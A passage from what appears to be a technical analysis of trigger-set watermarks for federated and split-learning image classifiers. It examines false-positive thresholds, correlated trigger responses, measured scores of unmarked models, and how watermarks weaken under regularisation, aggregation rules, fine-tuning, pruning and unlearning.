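So 45 matches are too few and 46 are enough. The published threshold is nevertheless 47%, one match more than the formula requires.

The extra match may come from a small inconsistency in the formula of Szyller and colleagues, which Tekgul and colleagues say they used. The verbal rule requires an error share *below* $e$, but the sum also includes the case where it is exactly $e$. With 100 triggers, the largest whole-percent value of $e$ that satisfies the formula is 0.54. The sum then counts up to 54 errors (46 or more matches) and comes to $2.8 \times 10^{-20}$. But under the verbal rule, a model with exactly 54 errors does not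 pass. It can make at most 53, so it needs at least 47 matches.

With 100 triggers, the stricter threshold hardly matters. It makes a chance pass about eight times rarer, but such a pass was already extremely unlikely. With few triggers and a loose α, one match can change the verdict. Le Merrer and colleagues want a p-value below 5% and give a limit of 6 errors for 20 triggers and 42 for 100. These limits are correct if a model must make *fewer* errors than the limit, as their algorithm requires. A coin-flipping model makes at most 5 errors in 20 with probability 2.1%. Taking "a maximum of 6 errors" literally raises that probability to 5.8%, above the paper's 5% level. For 100 triggers, the probability is 4.4% for at most 41 errors and 6.7% for at most 42.

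In the table, raising the threshold by only 25 matches cuts the odds of passing by chance from about one in a thousand to one in 18 billion billion, because near the threshold each further match makes a chance pass seven or eight times less likely. An undamaged copy matches nearly all the triggers, so the owner can usually require the extra matches.

If each guessing model has a $2^{-64}$ probability of passing, a judge who had tested one every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 2% chance of seeing even one pass. No experiment can confirm such a figure, since checking it directly would take far more than $10^{19}$ independent models. It comes from the formula and depends on the formula's assumptions. For example, doubling the chance level from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability of 47 or more matches from $3.6 \times 10^{-21}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is still tiny but more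 than a hundred billion times larger. The probability that the accused is innocent is a separate quantity that depends on the rest of the evidence.

I would therefore read "confidence above $1-2^{-64}$" as "guessing is ruled out".

### How the threshold changes with classes and triggers

The 47% threshold is for 100 triggers, ten classes and a probability of passing by chance below $2^{-64}$. The next table gives the smallest number of matches that keeps the probability below this limit for other numbers of triggers and classes, assuming a chance level of $1/m$ and independent answers.

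| Triggers | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | impossible | 20 (100%) | 13 (65%) |
| 50 | impossible | 32 (64%) | 16 (32%) |
| 100 | 93 (93%) | 46 (46%) | 20 (20%) |
| 200 | 163 (81.5%) | 68 (34%) | 26 (13%) |

The probability that one trigger matches by chance is $1/m$, which is 1/2 for a two-class model and 1/100 for a 100-class model. The probability that all $n$ triggers match by chance is $m^{-n}$. To get this below $2^{-64}$, an owner needs at least 65 triggers for two classes, 20 for ten classes and 10 for a hundred. This is why two of the cells in the table are impossible. Even if a two-class model gives all 50 assigned labels, random guessing would do the same with a probability of about $10^{-15}$, which is above $2^{-64}$.

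Two-class models are a realistic case, for example when hospitals train a shared model to decide whether a scan shows a tumour. The 47% threshold would be useless for such a model, because an independent model would match about half of the 100 triggers by chance and would reach 47 or more with a probability of about 76%. The correct threshold of 93 would allow only seven wrong answers, so a thief could make the test fail by damaging the watermark slightly.

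The more triggers there are, the lower the percentage a model has to match, because a guessing model's match rate tends to be closer to chance over more triggers. A guessing model is far less likely to match 1,000 triggers out of 2,000 than 10 out of 20. In *DeepTracer* (2025), which concerns models trained by a single party, the threshold for ten classes is only 20%, twice the chance level. This is enough because the calculation uses 2,000 queries, and a guessing model would get 400 or more of them right with a probability of about $10^{-40}$.

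If an owner keeps the 47% threshold but tests with only 50 triggers, a model needs 24 matches, and the probability of passing by chance rises to about $9 \times 10^{-12}$. This may still be low enough, but it is more than two billion times the probability for 100 triggers, so the owner can no longer claim a confidence of $1-2^{-64}$.

Here $n$ is the number of triggers the judge sends, not the number the owner embedded. Holding triggers back for later cases, as Yang and colleagues do, therefore raises the share that a suspect model has to match. If an owner with ten classes sends 20 triggers out of 100, the suspect model has to match all 20 to meet the $2^{-64}$ standard. The probability of matching at least 19 by chance is $1.8 \times 10^{-18}$, which is too high.

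Szyller and colleagues instead fix the tolerated error rate at 0.5 and calculate how many triggers they need. They want an even smaller probability of passing by chance, $5.4 \times 10^{-26}$, because they allow for a judge who tests a million registered watermarks. This requires 109 triggers for ten classes, 47 for a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, and 27 for 256 classes.

Adi and colleagues also give a formula for the number of triggers, but it can't be used as printed. They want the probability of a lucky pass to be at most $2^{-s}$ for a chosen security level $s$. (They write $n$ for this, which here is the number of triggers.) Instead of adding up the binomial terms, they apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general upper bound on the probability of a lucky streak, and arrive at

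$$|T| > \frac{s\,\ln 2}{\frac{1}{|L|}+\varepsilon-1},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of triggers and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error share. For any useful tolerance the denominator is negative. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.53$, it is −0.37, so the condition would hold for any trigger set at all. The usual form of the inequality gives

$$|T| \ge \frac{s\,\ln 2}{2\left(1-\varepsilon-\frac{1}{|L|}\right)^2},$$

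which comes to 163 triggers for the same values and $s = 64$. The exact binomial sum shows that 100 triggers are already enough, so the corrected bound is safe but wasteful. A computer adds up the exact sum in an instant, and there is little reason to use the bound.

### Accuracy, chance level and false-positive probability

Three different numbers go by similar names in this literature, and all three are often percentages.

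- **Trigger-set accuracy** is a measurement on one model, such as the 7% that Adi and colleagues found for their unmarked CIFAR-10 model.
- **The chance level** is the probability that an independent model matches one trigger. For ten classes the usual assumption is 10%.
- **The false-positive probability** is the probability that an independent model passes the whole test. With 100 triggers, a chance level of 10% and a threshold of 47%, the formula gives $3.6 \times 10^{-21}$.

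The first two are often close, because an independent model's trigger-set accuracy should be near the chance level. The third is usually smaller by many orders of magnitude and, unlike the other two, depends on the threshold.

Yang and colleagues confuse an unmarked model's trigger-set accuracy with the test's false-positive rate, though their mathematics is otherwise right. One of their design goals is a "low false positive rate", which they define as a trigger-set accuracy near or below $1/k$ for an unmarked model with $k$ classes. They then report a maximum false-positive rate of 11% for unmarked federated models, meaning that none of these models gave the assigned label on more than 11% of the triggers. If the test's false-positive rate really were 11%, it would accuse about one innocent developer in nine. The measured accuracy is reassuring, because it is close to guessing and far below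 the 87% or more that their watermarked models still reached after fine-tuning.

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues set their threshold with the correct binomial sum and require that sum to be negligible, so the false-positive probability of their verification protocol is tiny. The 11% false-positive rate in their experiments is the accuracy of a model. It therefore can't be compared with the $2^{-64}$ of Tekgul and colleagues, which is the error probability of a test, to judge which scheme is safer.

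Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, account for chance matches differently. Restating the test of Adi and colleagues, they count the triggers on which the model fails to give the assigned label, subtract $|T|/|L|$, and accept the model if the result is at most $\varepsilon|T|$. They explain the subtraction as a correction for the matches that an unmarked model gets at random. Such a correction should make the test harder to pass, but the rule as printed makes it easier. With 100 triggers and ten classes, it takes ten errors off every model's count. In any case, the threshold has to guard against an unmarked model getting 30 or 40 more matches than average by chance, and subtracting the average does not show how often that will happen.

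Measuring a false-positive rate requires running the whole test many times on models unrelated to the triggers and counting the passes. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* reports 36,000 such tests for each dataset, some on unmarked models and some on models marked with a different key. That is enough to check a test designed to give a false positive once in a thousand times. For a test at $2^{-64}$, it would show only that false positives are rarer than about one in ten thousand, even if no model passed.

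## False positives: what independently trained models score

The binomial formula gives the correct false-positive rate if an independently trained model matches each trigger's label with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of classes, and its matches are statistically independent across triggers. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition. A network that has never seen a noise image may classify all noise images alike, and it may favour some classes over others. Either tendency can raise the false-positive rate, even if the owner is honest and fixed the triggers and labels before seeing the suspect model.

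### When many triggers get the same answer

Suppose an owner assigns the label "frog" to all 100 noise images, and an independently trained ten-class model puts every noise image in a single class. The model scores 100% if that class is "frog" and 0% otherwise. If that class is equally likely to be any of the ten, the model passes with probability 0.1, whatever the threshold. Its expected score is 10%, the same as for a model that guesses separately on each image, so the average score does not show this false-positive risk.

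An independently trained model that puts every trigger image in one class doesn't cause a false positive if the trigger labels vary. Tekgul and colleagues assign ten noise images to each of ten classes, so such a model scores exactly 10%.

As calculated earlier, a model that gives all ten images with a pattern the same random answer passes the test on the trigger set with probability 0.0016. (If it gives the ten patterns ten different classes, the probability is 0.0037.) Raising the threshold lowers the probability, but even if the owner requires all 100 assigned labels, a model with random answers for each pattern passes with probability $10^{-10}$, which is almost two billion times $2^{-64}$.

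These are limiting cases, and a real network probably behaves less uniformly. Suppose a model has a usual class for each pattern, but gives each image that class only half the time and a random class otherwise. If the usual class is the assigned label, which has probability 0.1, each of the pattern's ten images matches with probability 0.55. Otherwise, each matches with probability 0.05. The model then has about a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 47% or more.

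Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. Pollsters who interview several people from one household use it too, because relatives tend to agree. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the matches on two triggers from the same group. It is 0 if the matches are unrelated and 1 if the two triggers always match or miss together. For $n$ triggers in groups of $b$, the effective number is

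$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}.$$

In the half-and-half example, two images with the same pattern both match with probability $0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0325$. Two unrelated images would both match with probability 0.01. Dividing the difference, 0.0225, by the variance of a single match, 0.09, gives a correlation of $\rho = 0.25$. The 100 triggers are then equivalent to about 31 independent triggers.

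| What an independent model does with 100 noise triggers | Effective number | Probability of scoring at least 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every image separately | 100 | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Follows a favourite class for each pattern half the time | 31 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Gives all ten images with a pattern the same answer | 10 | 0.0016 |
| Gives all 100 images the same answer, and all share one label | 1 | 0.1 |

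The effective number gives the correct spread of scores, but only a rough estimate of the probability of rare events. Putting 31 triggers into the binomial formula gives a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is about 17 times too low. An owner who wants a small false-positive probability should therefore not simply replace $n$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$.

Adding triggers may not help if they all share one label, because the whole set is then a single group and its effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.01$, 100 triggers are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and 2,000 are equivalent to about 95. With $\rho = 0.1$, both sets are equivalent to fewer than ten.

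Testing a handful of independently trained, unmarked models can expose a trigger set that many such models would pass, although it can't confirm a tiny error rate. Models trained on similar data may well label noise alike, so if one labels it "frog", others probably do too. The one-in-ten probability is the chance that the owner happens to choose the label such models give. Once the label is fixed, most unmarked models may pass, or almost none. If half of them would pass, the chance that five independently trained models all fail is only about 3%.

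### Scores of unmarked models

Adi and colleagues ran their 100 abstract images through unmarked versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The CIFAR-10 version matched the assigned labels on 7% of the images, the CIFAR-100 version on 1%, and the ImageNet version, which has 1,000 classes, on none. Random guessing would match 10%, 1% and 0.1%. So $1/m$ looks about right for abstract images with randomly drawn labels.

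Other triggers give quite different results. *DeepTracer* compares ten marking methods, most of them older designs by other groups, and reports an unmarked model's score on each method's triggers. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (Guo and Potkonjak, 2019) reports measurements of unmarked models on triggers made from ordinary photographs, though for a different purpose. None of these models were trained with federated learning.

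| Triggers | Unmarked model | Task | Guessing | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, varied labels (Adi and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% |
| The same | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1% |
| The same | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.1% | 0% |
| Abstract images, varied labels (*DeepTracer*) | Small VGG-type network | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.7% |
| The same | Small convolutional network | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 12.6% |
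| Unrelated images, one shared label (*DeepTracer*) | Small VGG-type network | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 18.6% |
| The same | Small convolutional network | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 1.1% |
| Photographs with a coloured key (Guo and Potkonjak) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.1% |
| Photographs with a logo (Guo and Potkonjak) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Photographs with a coloured key (Guo and Potkonjak) | Five VGG-13 networks | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.15% on average |
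| Digits with a key (Guo and Potkonjak) | Small convolutional network | MNIST | 10% | 0.25% |

The unrelated images gave both a very high and a very low score. This is expected when all triggers share one label, because the score then depends on how often the model happens to choose that class for odd pictures. A model's scores for the ten possible labels always add up to 100%, so if "frog" gets 1.1%, the other nine share 98.9%, and at least one of them gets more than 10%. An owner who picks the label blindly could therefore get a high or a low score.

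A score of 18.6% is nearly twice the assumed chance level, but that alone would cause very few false positives in a test with 100 triggers. If an independent model matched each trigger with probability 0.186, and its answers were unrelated to one another, it would reach the 47% needed to pass with probability of about $9 \times 10^{-11}$. The chance level would have to rise to about 0.32 before one independent model in a thousand passed. For a test of this size, correlated answers are therefore a greater danger than a higher chance level.

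A photograph has a correct label, so a good classifier rarely gives it the wrong label assigned to it as a trigger. Guo and Potkonjak used this deliberately. They searched for the best place to add a secret pattern to photographs so that models not trained on the pattern would still classify them correctly.

The search method, differential evolution, starts with a population of randomly placed patterns. For each one, it makes a rival by taking a pattern from the population and adding a weighted difference between two others. It then keeps whichever of the two lets an unmarked ResNet-18 recognise the objects in more of 640 training images with the pattern on them. On CIFAR-10, the key's 64 coloured pixels moved to the edges of the image over many generations, away from the object. On MNIST, a network recognised as few as 83.3% of the digits under a randomly placed key and 99.3% after the search.

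The search used ResNet-18, so that model's low score could understate the rate of accidental matches. Guo and Potkonjak therefore also tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, and the search reduced accidental matches on those models too. Compared with a randomly placed key of the same strength, it cut the share of accidental matches by up to ten times, and by about half for logos. They then trained five new VGG-13 networks, which scored 1.15% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.06 points. The five scores were therefore very close together, which gives no sign that large groups of these triggers match or miss together.

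The lower chance level greatly reduces the error probability. If a model may miss five of 20 triggers, a guessing model passes with probability $9 \times 10^{-12}$ at a chance level of 10%, but $5 \times 10^{-25}$ at the 1.27% measured for the logo. (Like Yang and colleagues, the paper calls the score itself a "false positive rate".) The usual $1/m$ is a cautious assumption for triggers of this kind, but a server without task data can't make such triggers.

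### A calculation with 2,000 triggers and one label

All triggers in *DeepTracer* have the same label. To make a trigger for CIFAR-10, the owner shrinks photographs of an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck to a quarter of their size and combines them into one image. The protected model learns to label every such collage a frog.

The owner picks the class "frog" because a benign model, one trained without any watermark, gives it the lowest average probability on the collages. The owner then discards every collage that the benign model still labels "frog", along with any that the protected model or a simulated stolen copy fails to label "frog". From the rest, the owner keeps the 2,000 that the simulated copy labels "frog" with the most confidence.

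The false-positive calculation does not account for any of this. The earlier probability of about $10^{-40}$ for the 20% threshold assumes 2,000 independent answers and a chance level of 1/10. The chance level should be below 1/10, because "frog" is the least likely answer, and this would make the true probability lower. But the answers are very unlikely to be independent, since the triggers are 2,000 variations on one theme with one label, and this would make it higher. In the worst case, an independently trained model that responds to froglike features in the collages would match most of the trigger labels. The calculation does not estimate how likely such a model is.

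*DeepTracer* reports a score of 0% for unmarked models in its main comparison, but that figure is weak evidence if the same model was used to filter the triggers, because the filter removes every accidental match on that model. A more informative set of trials uses CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in different ways.

| How the independent model was trained | Share of triggers labelled "frog" |
|---|---|
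| On CIFAR-10, in the ordinary way | 0.06% |
| On similar photographs from another collection | 0.87% |
| With MixUp, which blends two photographs | 0.31% |
| With CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another | 4.50% |
| With another group's watermark made from combined photographs | 5.93% and 6.58% |
| With the same method, but other source classes and another label | 7.64% |
| With the same method and source classes, but another label | 3.29% |

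None of these models comes near 20%, so the threshold has produced no false positives so far. But the scores differ by a factor of more than 100, and they are highest for models whose training included composite images. This matters because an accused developer may innocently use CutMix or protect a model with the same published method. An owner who tested only ordinary models would see 0.06% and might set the threshold much too low.

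*DeepTracer* reports a 0% false-positive rate in each case, after repeating the training with different random starting points, but does not report how many models this involved. If $N$ independently trained models all fail the test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is about $3/N$, which is 10% for 30 models and 0.1% for 3,000. The distance between the measured scores and the threshold is stronger evidence than the 0% rate.

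Any honest owner can also use the filter. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the unmarked model's score from 6.39% to zero for a design that writes text on photographs, and from 2.36% and 2.01% to zero for two designs that combine photographs. To learn whether the improvement is real, the owner has to score the remaining triggers on independent models that were not used in the filtering.

### A false-positive rate checked by experiment

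The October 2026 study *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* measured the false positive rate of its complete verification test, which uses a secret trigger set in the usual way. The study does not cover federated learning, and its classifiers are unusual. They have one long vector per class and assign each input to the class whose vector is most similar to the encoded input.

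Training thousands of independent models would take a lot of compute, so the researchers varied the triggers instead. Each trigger set contains 50 synthetic inputs, such as simple geometric patterns, with random labels, all generated from a secret key. In each of the 36,000 trials per dataset, the researchers generated a trigger set from a fresh key and ran it through a model that had never learned it.

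| Dataset (classes) | Matches required out of 50 | False-positive rate from the formula | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 11 | 0.935% | 0.925% |
| | 14 | 0.029% | 0.014% |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 11 | 0.935% | 0.966% |
| | 14 | 0.029% | 0.042% |
| ISOLET, spoken letters (26) | 7 | 0.291% | 0.281% |
| | 8 | 0.061% | 0.067% |
| UCI-HAR, motion sensors (6) | 16 | 0.573% | 0.547% |
| | 18 | 0.077% | 0.056% |

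The measured rates agree well with the formula. The largest relative differences are in the two rows with the lowest expected rate, where the formula predicts about ten false positives in 36,000 trials. MNIST had five and Fashion-MNIST fifteen, but chance could easily produce gaps of that size.

The formula applies here because the key assigns each trigger a separate random label, so no pattern in the suspect model's predictions can bias the test.

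Patterned noise gives up that protection to make training easier. A compromise would be to use many more patterns, with a random label for each. Twenty patterns with five images each would probably still be much easier to learn than 100 unrelated images, though nobody seems to have measured this. If a model gave all five images of a pattern the same label, it would need to match at least ten of the twenty patterns to reach 47%. The probability of that is about $7 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with 0.0016 when only ten patterns are used.

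The trials test the procedure's average behavior over many keys but vary the models much less, because the study used only three random seeds. That is enough to test the formula, which depends on the randomness of the labels. An owner whose triggers share labels can't rely on this result and would have to vary the models as well.

### What two federated schemes measured

Yang and colleagues did run their triggers through unmarked federated models, and got the maximum score of 11% mentioned earlier. Their noise images come in ten kinds, one for each label, so the danger of blocks applies to them too. If each model had put all the images of a kind in one class, chosen at random for each kind, about a quarter of the models would have scored 20% or more, assuming equal numbers of each kind. The 11% maximum suggests that this rarely happened. The models may instead have put nearly all the noise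 images in one class, which would be harmless because it would give a score of about 10%.

Li and colleagues rely on the binomial formula alone, with the usual chance level of $1/m$. In their worst case for ten clients and CIFAR-10, the model gave 97% of a client's 300 labels, which is 291 matches. The p-value they report is almost entirely the probability of exactly that many matches:

$$\binom{300}{291}\,(0.1)^{291}\,(0.9)^{9} \approx 1.86 \times 10^{-275}.$$

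Their other p-values for trigger sets of this kind are calculated the same way, including $4.02 \times 10^{-142}$ for 147 matches out of 150. A p-value like $10^{-275}$ combines 291 matches from the experiment with a chance level from the assumption, so it is weaker experimental evidence than it looks.

The chance level for an independent model may not be 10% here, because the triggers are adversarial examples. Li and colleagues compute the alterations on a small network with three convolutional layers. Alterations made for one network often fool others too, which researchers call transfer. If a trigger transfers, an independent model gives the assigned label without having learned the watermark. Otherwise, it probably recognises the original object and gives its true label. The chance level could therefore be far above 10% or close to zero.

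How much this matters depends on the score. The next table shows two of the paper's results recalculated for other chance levels, still assuming independent answers. The second result comes from an experiment in which only some clients trained in each round. In that experiment, the model matched 68.75% of a client's 80 labels.

| Chance level | Probability of at least 291 matches out of 300 | Probability of at least 55 matches out of 80 |
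|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (assumed in the paper) | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁷⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | almost 1 |

A nearly perfect score remains strong evidence even if transfer is common. With 55 matches out of 80, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the assumed chance level. A level of 0.5 has precedent, since Le Merrer and colleagues assume it for their triggers near the boundary between two classes.

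Li and colleagues report no test of their own triggers on independent models. Their closest experiment tested counterfeit triggers on the protected model. These were adversarial examples that an outsider might make on a substitute network, starting from images unrelated to the private training data. With 100 to 500 counterfeits, the protected CIFAR-10 model gave the intended labels to between 9.3% and 11.2% of them, compared with at least 99.5% of the real triggers.

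This is some evidence against transfer, because alterations made on one network had no visible effect on another. But the test ran counterfeit triggers on the marked model, whereas a false positive involves real triggers and an unmarked model. Real triggers are made from different images, the clients' own task photographs, and a model that resists the alteration should score below 10% on those triggers. The paper also compares honest clients with freeriders, who join the federation without training, but that comparison uses bits read from the models' weights, not triggers.

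Li and colleagues did not report how a federated model trained without a watermark scores on a client's trigger set. They had already trained such models to test whether watermarking harms accuracy, and scoring one on a trigger set would have taken at most 300 queries.

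## False negatives: when a copied model falls below the threshold

A stolen copy can fall below the threshold because the protected model never learned the triggers well, because the thief weakened the watermark, or because the service recognises the test queries and answers them differently. An owner can catch a poorly learned watermark by testing each version of the model on the triggers before the server sends it out. Damage by a thief is harder to predict, and the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own schemes or other people's. Recognising the queries defeats the test even if the copied model's watermark is intact.

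### Watermarks that are weak from the start

Federated models learn their triggers almost perfectly under good conditions. The table gives the average trigger-set accuracy Li and colleagues measured when every client embedded its own triggers.

| Model and task | Clients | 50 triggers each | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| | 10 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
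| | 20 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 98.9% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| | 10 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| | 20 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

AlexNet loses a point or two of accuracy as the trigger sets grow, and ResNet-18 loses none. With 20 clients and 300 triggers each, a model has to memorise 6,000 wrong answers, and both networks learned about 99% of them. When Li and colleagues gave ten clients very different mixes of classes, AlexNet's accuracy on its real task fell to about 82%, but its trigger-set accuracy stayed above 99%.

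How the server combines the updates matters much more. Some federations use differential privacy, which adds random noise to each client's update so that nobody can work out what the client's data contained. Others replace the plain average with a rule that ignores suspicious updates, so that a malicious client can't wreck the model. One such rule, the trimmed mean, sorts the clients' values for each parameter and discards the highest and lowest before averaging. The next table is for ten clients with 80 triggers each. Its figures for noise and partial participation are the worst cases that Li and colleagues list.

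| Training condition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | – |
| Noise for privacy | 97.5% | 93.75% |
| Only some clients train in each round | 68.75% | 62.5% |
| Multi-Krum (keeps the updates most like the others) | 79.8% | – |
| Bulyan (combines this with trimming) | 68.7% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 63.25% | – |

These aggregation rules ignore updates that look unlike the other clients' updates, and a client that trains on secret triggers with wrong labels probably sends such an update. WAFFLE should avoid this problem because its server trains on the triggers after combining the updates, so Tekgul and colleagues expect it to work with any aggregation rule.

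Partial participation noticeably lowered trigger-set accuracy only when a fifth or fewer of the ten clients trained in each round. But a fifth is a high share for a federation of phones, where the server may pick a few hundred devices out of millions.

Every copy in the table would still pass a strict test if nobody tampered with it. With 80 triggers, ten classes and a chance level of 10%, a false-positive probability below $2^{-64}$ requires 41 matches, or 51%. With 100 classes, it requires at most 20. But some copies pass by a smaller margin. After plain averaging, a CIFAR-10 copy matches about 79 triggers and fails only once it has lost 39 of them. After the trimmed mean, it starts with about 51 and fails once it has lost 11.

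### Small networks and hard tasks

A small network or a hard task may leave too little spare capacity to memorise the triggers. Szyller and colleagues tested this outside federated learning by mislabelling 250 ordinary training images and training networks of different sizes on the whole dataset. In some runs they added regularisation, which discourages memorisation. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. The table shows CIFAR-10 models at the end of training.

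| Network | Regularisation | Trigger-set accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers, about 6 million parameters | None | 73% | 76% |
| | Dropout, 0.3 | 25% | 70% |
| | Dropout, 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| | Weight decay | 25% | 47% |
| ResNet-34, about 21 million parameters | None | 98% | 89% |
| | Weight decay | 97% | 81% |
| DenseNet-121 | Dropout, 0.3 | 97% | 86% |
| | Dropout, 0.5 | 98% | 87% |

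The small network with 0.5 dropout is the worrying case because it does its task about as well as the one without regularisation but matches only a quarter of the trigger labels. With 250 triggers and ten classes, a test needs 78 matches, about 31%, to keep the probability that a guessing model passes below $2^{-64}$, so this model would be a false negative. Szyller and colleagues suggest raising the tolerated error rate to 0.8 in such cases, so that 20% is enough. That would catch the model, but a guessing model would then pass about once in 600,000 tests.

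A network's size alone does not determine how many triggers it classifies correctly. DenseNet-121 did well on CIFAR-10, but it ended with only 21% to 32% of the triggers correct when trained on 256 object classes with dropout. The result also depends on when the model is copied. The small network without regularisation classified 93% of the triggers correctly at one point during training and 73% at the end.

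The thief chose the training settings in this experiment, but in a federation the owner chooses them. An owner who regularises heavily to get a compact model for phones could therefore weaken the watermark by accident. The experiment's triggers are also harder to learn than WAFFLE's patterned noise.

### Split federated learning, language models and graphs

In split federated learning, each client trains only the first few layers of the network and sends their output to the server, which trains the rest. This suits weak devices, and because of the split, a client never holds the whole model. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* describes RISE, a scheme in which both the server and the clients watermark the model. The server hides bits in the weights of its layers. Each client stamps a private pattern on some of its own images and gives them all the same wrong label.

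With ten clients, trigger-set accuracy depended on the network and the task.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 80.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.97% | 69.9% | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 97.2% |

MobileNetV2 has about 2.2 million parameters, a fifth as many as ResNet-18. It learned the triggers perfectly when the main task had ten classes but poorly when it had a hundred, which fits the idea that a model needs spare capacity to learn the watermark.

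Trigger-set accuracy can also fall when more clients take part. RISE kept 98.2% of the triggers with 40 clients on CIFAR-10 and 93.9% with 50. The RISE paper compares this with FedIPR, Li and colleagues' scheme, which it adapts to the split setting. FedIPR's trigger-set accuracy was 100% with ten clients, 58.2% with 40 and 67.1% with 50. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it fell to 31.25% with 50 clients, which would be a false negative at WAFFLE's threshold of 47%.

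The comparison runs a rival scheme in a setting its designers never intended, which weakens it. The paper also prints the same five trigger-set accuracies for RISE on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error. The p-values beside the rates, about 0.008 in several cases, come from a test that compares the ranks of two groups of runs. With five runs in each group, the smallest p-value the test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079. These p-values therefore reflect how few runs there were and can't be compared with $2^{-64}$.

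Li and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on two text tasks. They give detection rates for the bits hidden in its weights but not for its triggers, so all their trigger-set figures come from image tasks.

Models that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as molecules, are a harder case. *FedGMark* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from centralised training that replaces part of a graph with a random pattern of links. Federated models learned only 38% to 57% of these triggers, before any attack. The paper's own method trains a small network to design the pattern for each graph and each client, which raised the share learned to between 56% and 90%.

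Even a copied model that matches 90% of the triggers may fall below the threshold. Three of the four datasets have two classes, and with a chance level of one half, a model needs 93 matches out of 100 to meet the $2^{-64}$ standard. The real chance level is probably lower, because each trigger is an ordinary graph paired with the wrong label, and an unmarked model will often give the correct one. But these models are right only 70% to 85% of the time, so an unmarked model would still give the wrong label fairly often.

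### Removing the watermark from a stolen copy

Tekgul and colleagues tested whether a thief could remove WAFFLE's watermark by fine-tuning the copy on the thief's own data, by pruning the copy and retraining it, or by unlearning. In unlearning, the thief uses a tool called Neural Cleanse to guess what the triggers look like, then trains the model to ignore them. The next table gives results for one thief among 100 clients, with ranges over the four training schedules.

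| Attack | MNIST: triggers | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: triggers | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 98.8–99.0% | 99–100% | 85.6–85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 100 passes | 88–98% | 98.5–98.9% | 93–99.8% | 84.6–85.6% |
| Pruning | Below 47% only with heavy pruning | Down more than 5 points by then | Below 47% only with heavy pruning | Down more than 5 points by then |
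| Unlearning | Above 47% | – | 25–35% | 74–76% |

Fine-tuning had little effect on the watermark. In the worst case, 20 passes cut trigger-set accuracy from 99% to 88%, and it stayed there after another 80. Pruning brought a copied model below the threshold, but only after removing roughly 70% of the MNIST network or 50% of the CIFAR-10 network, which made the model noticeably worse at its main task.

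On CIFAR-10, unlearning brought the copied model below the threshold every time. Tekgul and colleagues still count the watermark as robust, because they require only that a thief can't remove it without losing more than five points of test accuracy, and the unlearned copies lost between 9 and 12. That definition is reasonable, but the copies are still false negatives, because the thief has a working model that is right three times out of four and the owner's test doesn't identify it as a copy. Whether such a model is worth selling depends on the market. The thief in this experiment was helped by knowing that the triggers carried a different pattern for each class.

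The attack does less harm to the model's accuracy when the thief has more data. When ten clients pooled their data, unlearning left CIFAR-10 copies with 20% to 39% of the triggers and lowered test accuracy by 5 to 7 points. With 40 clients, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. Fine-tuning alone worked only with data from half of all clients, and pruning only with data from 40%. Tekgul and colleagues conclude that a thief with more than a tenth of all the training data could remove the watermark without harming the model. They consider this unlikely in a large federation, where each client holds a tiny fraction of the data and won't want to share it with strangers. Registering many fake clients doesn't help the thief, because they bring no new data.

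The argument is sound for phones but fails for a federation of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, because each hospital already holds a tenth of it.

Papers on other federated schemes report similar or better results. In FedIPR, trigger-set accuracy stayed above 90% through 50 passes of fine-tuning and after a thief pruned up to 60% of the network. In RISE, it stayed above 99.8% after fine-tuning and at 99.6% after unlearning. Storing RISE's parameters as 8-bit integers, which people also do legitimately to make models cheaper to run, left trigger-set accuracy at 92.4% but cut test accuracy from 81.8% to 63.9%.

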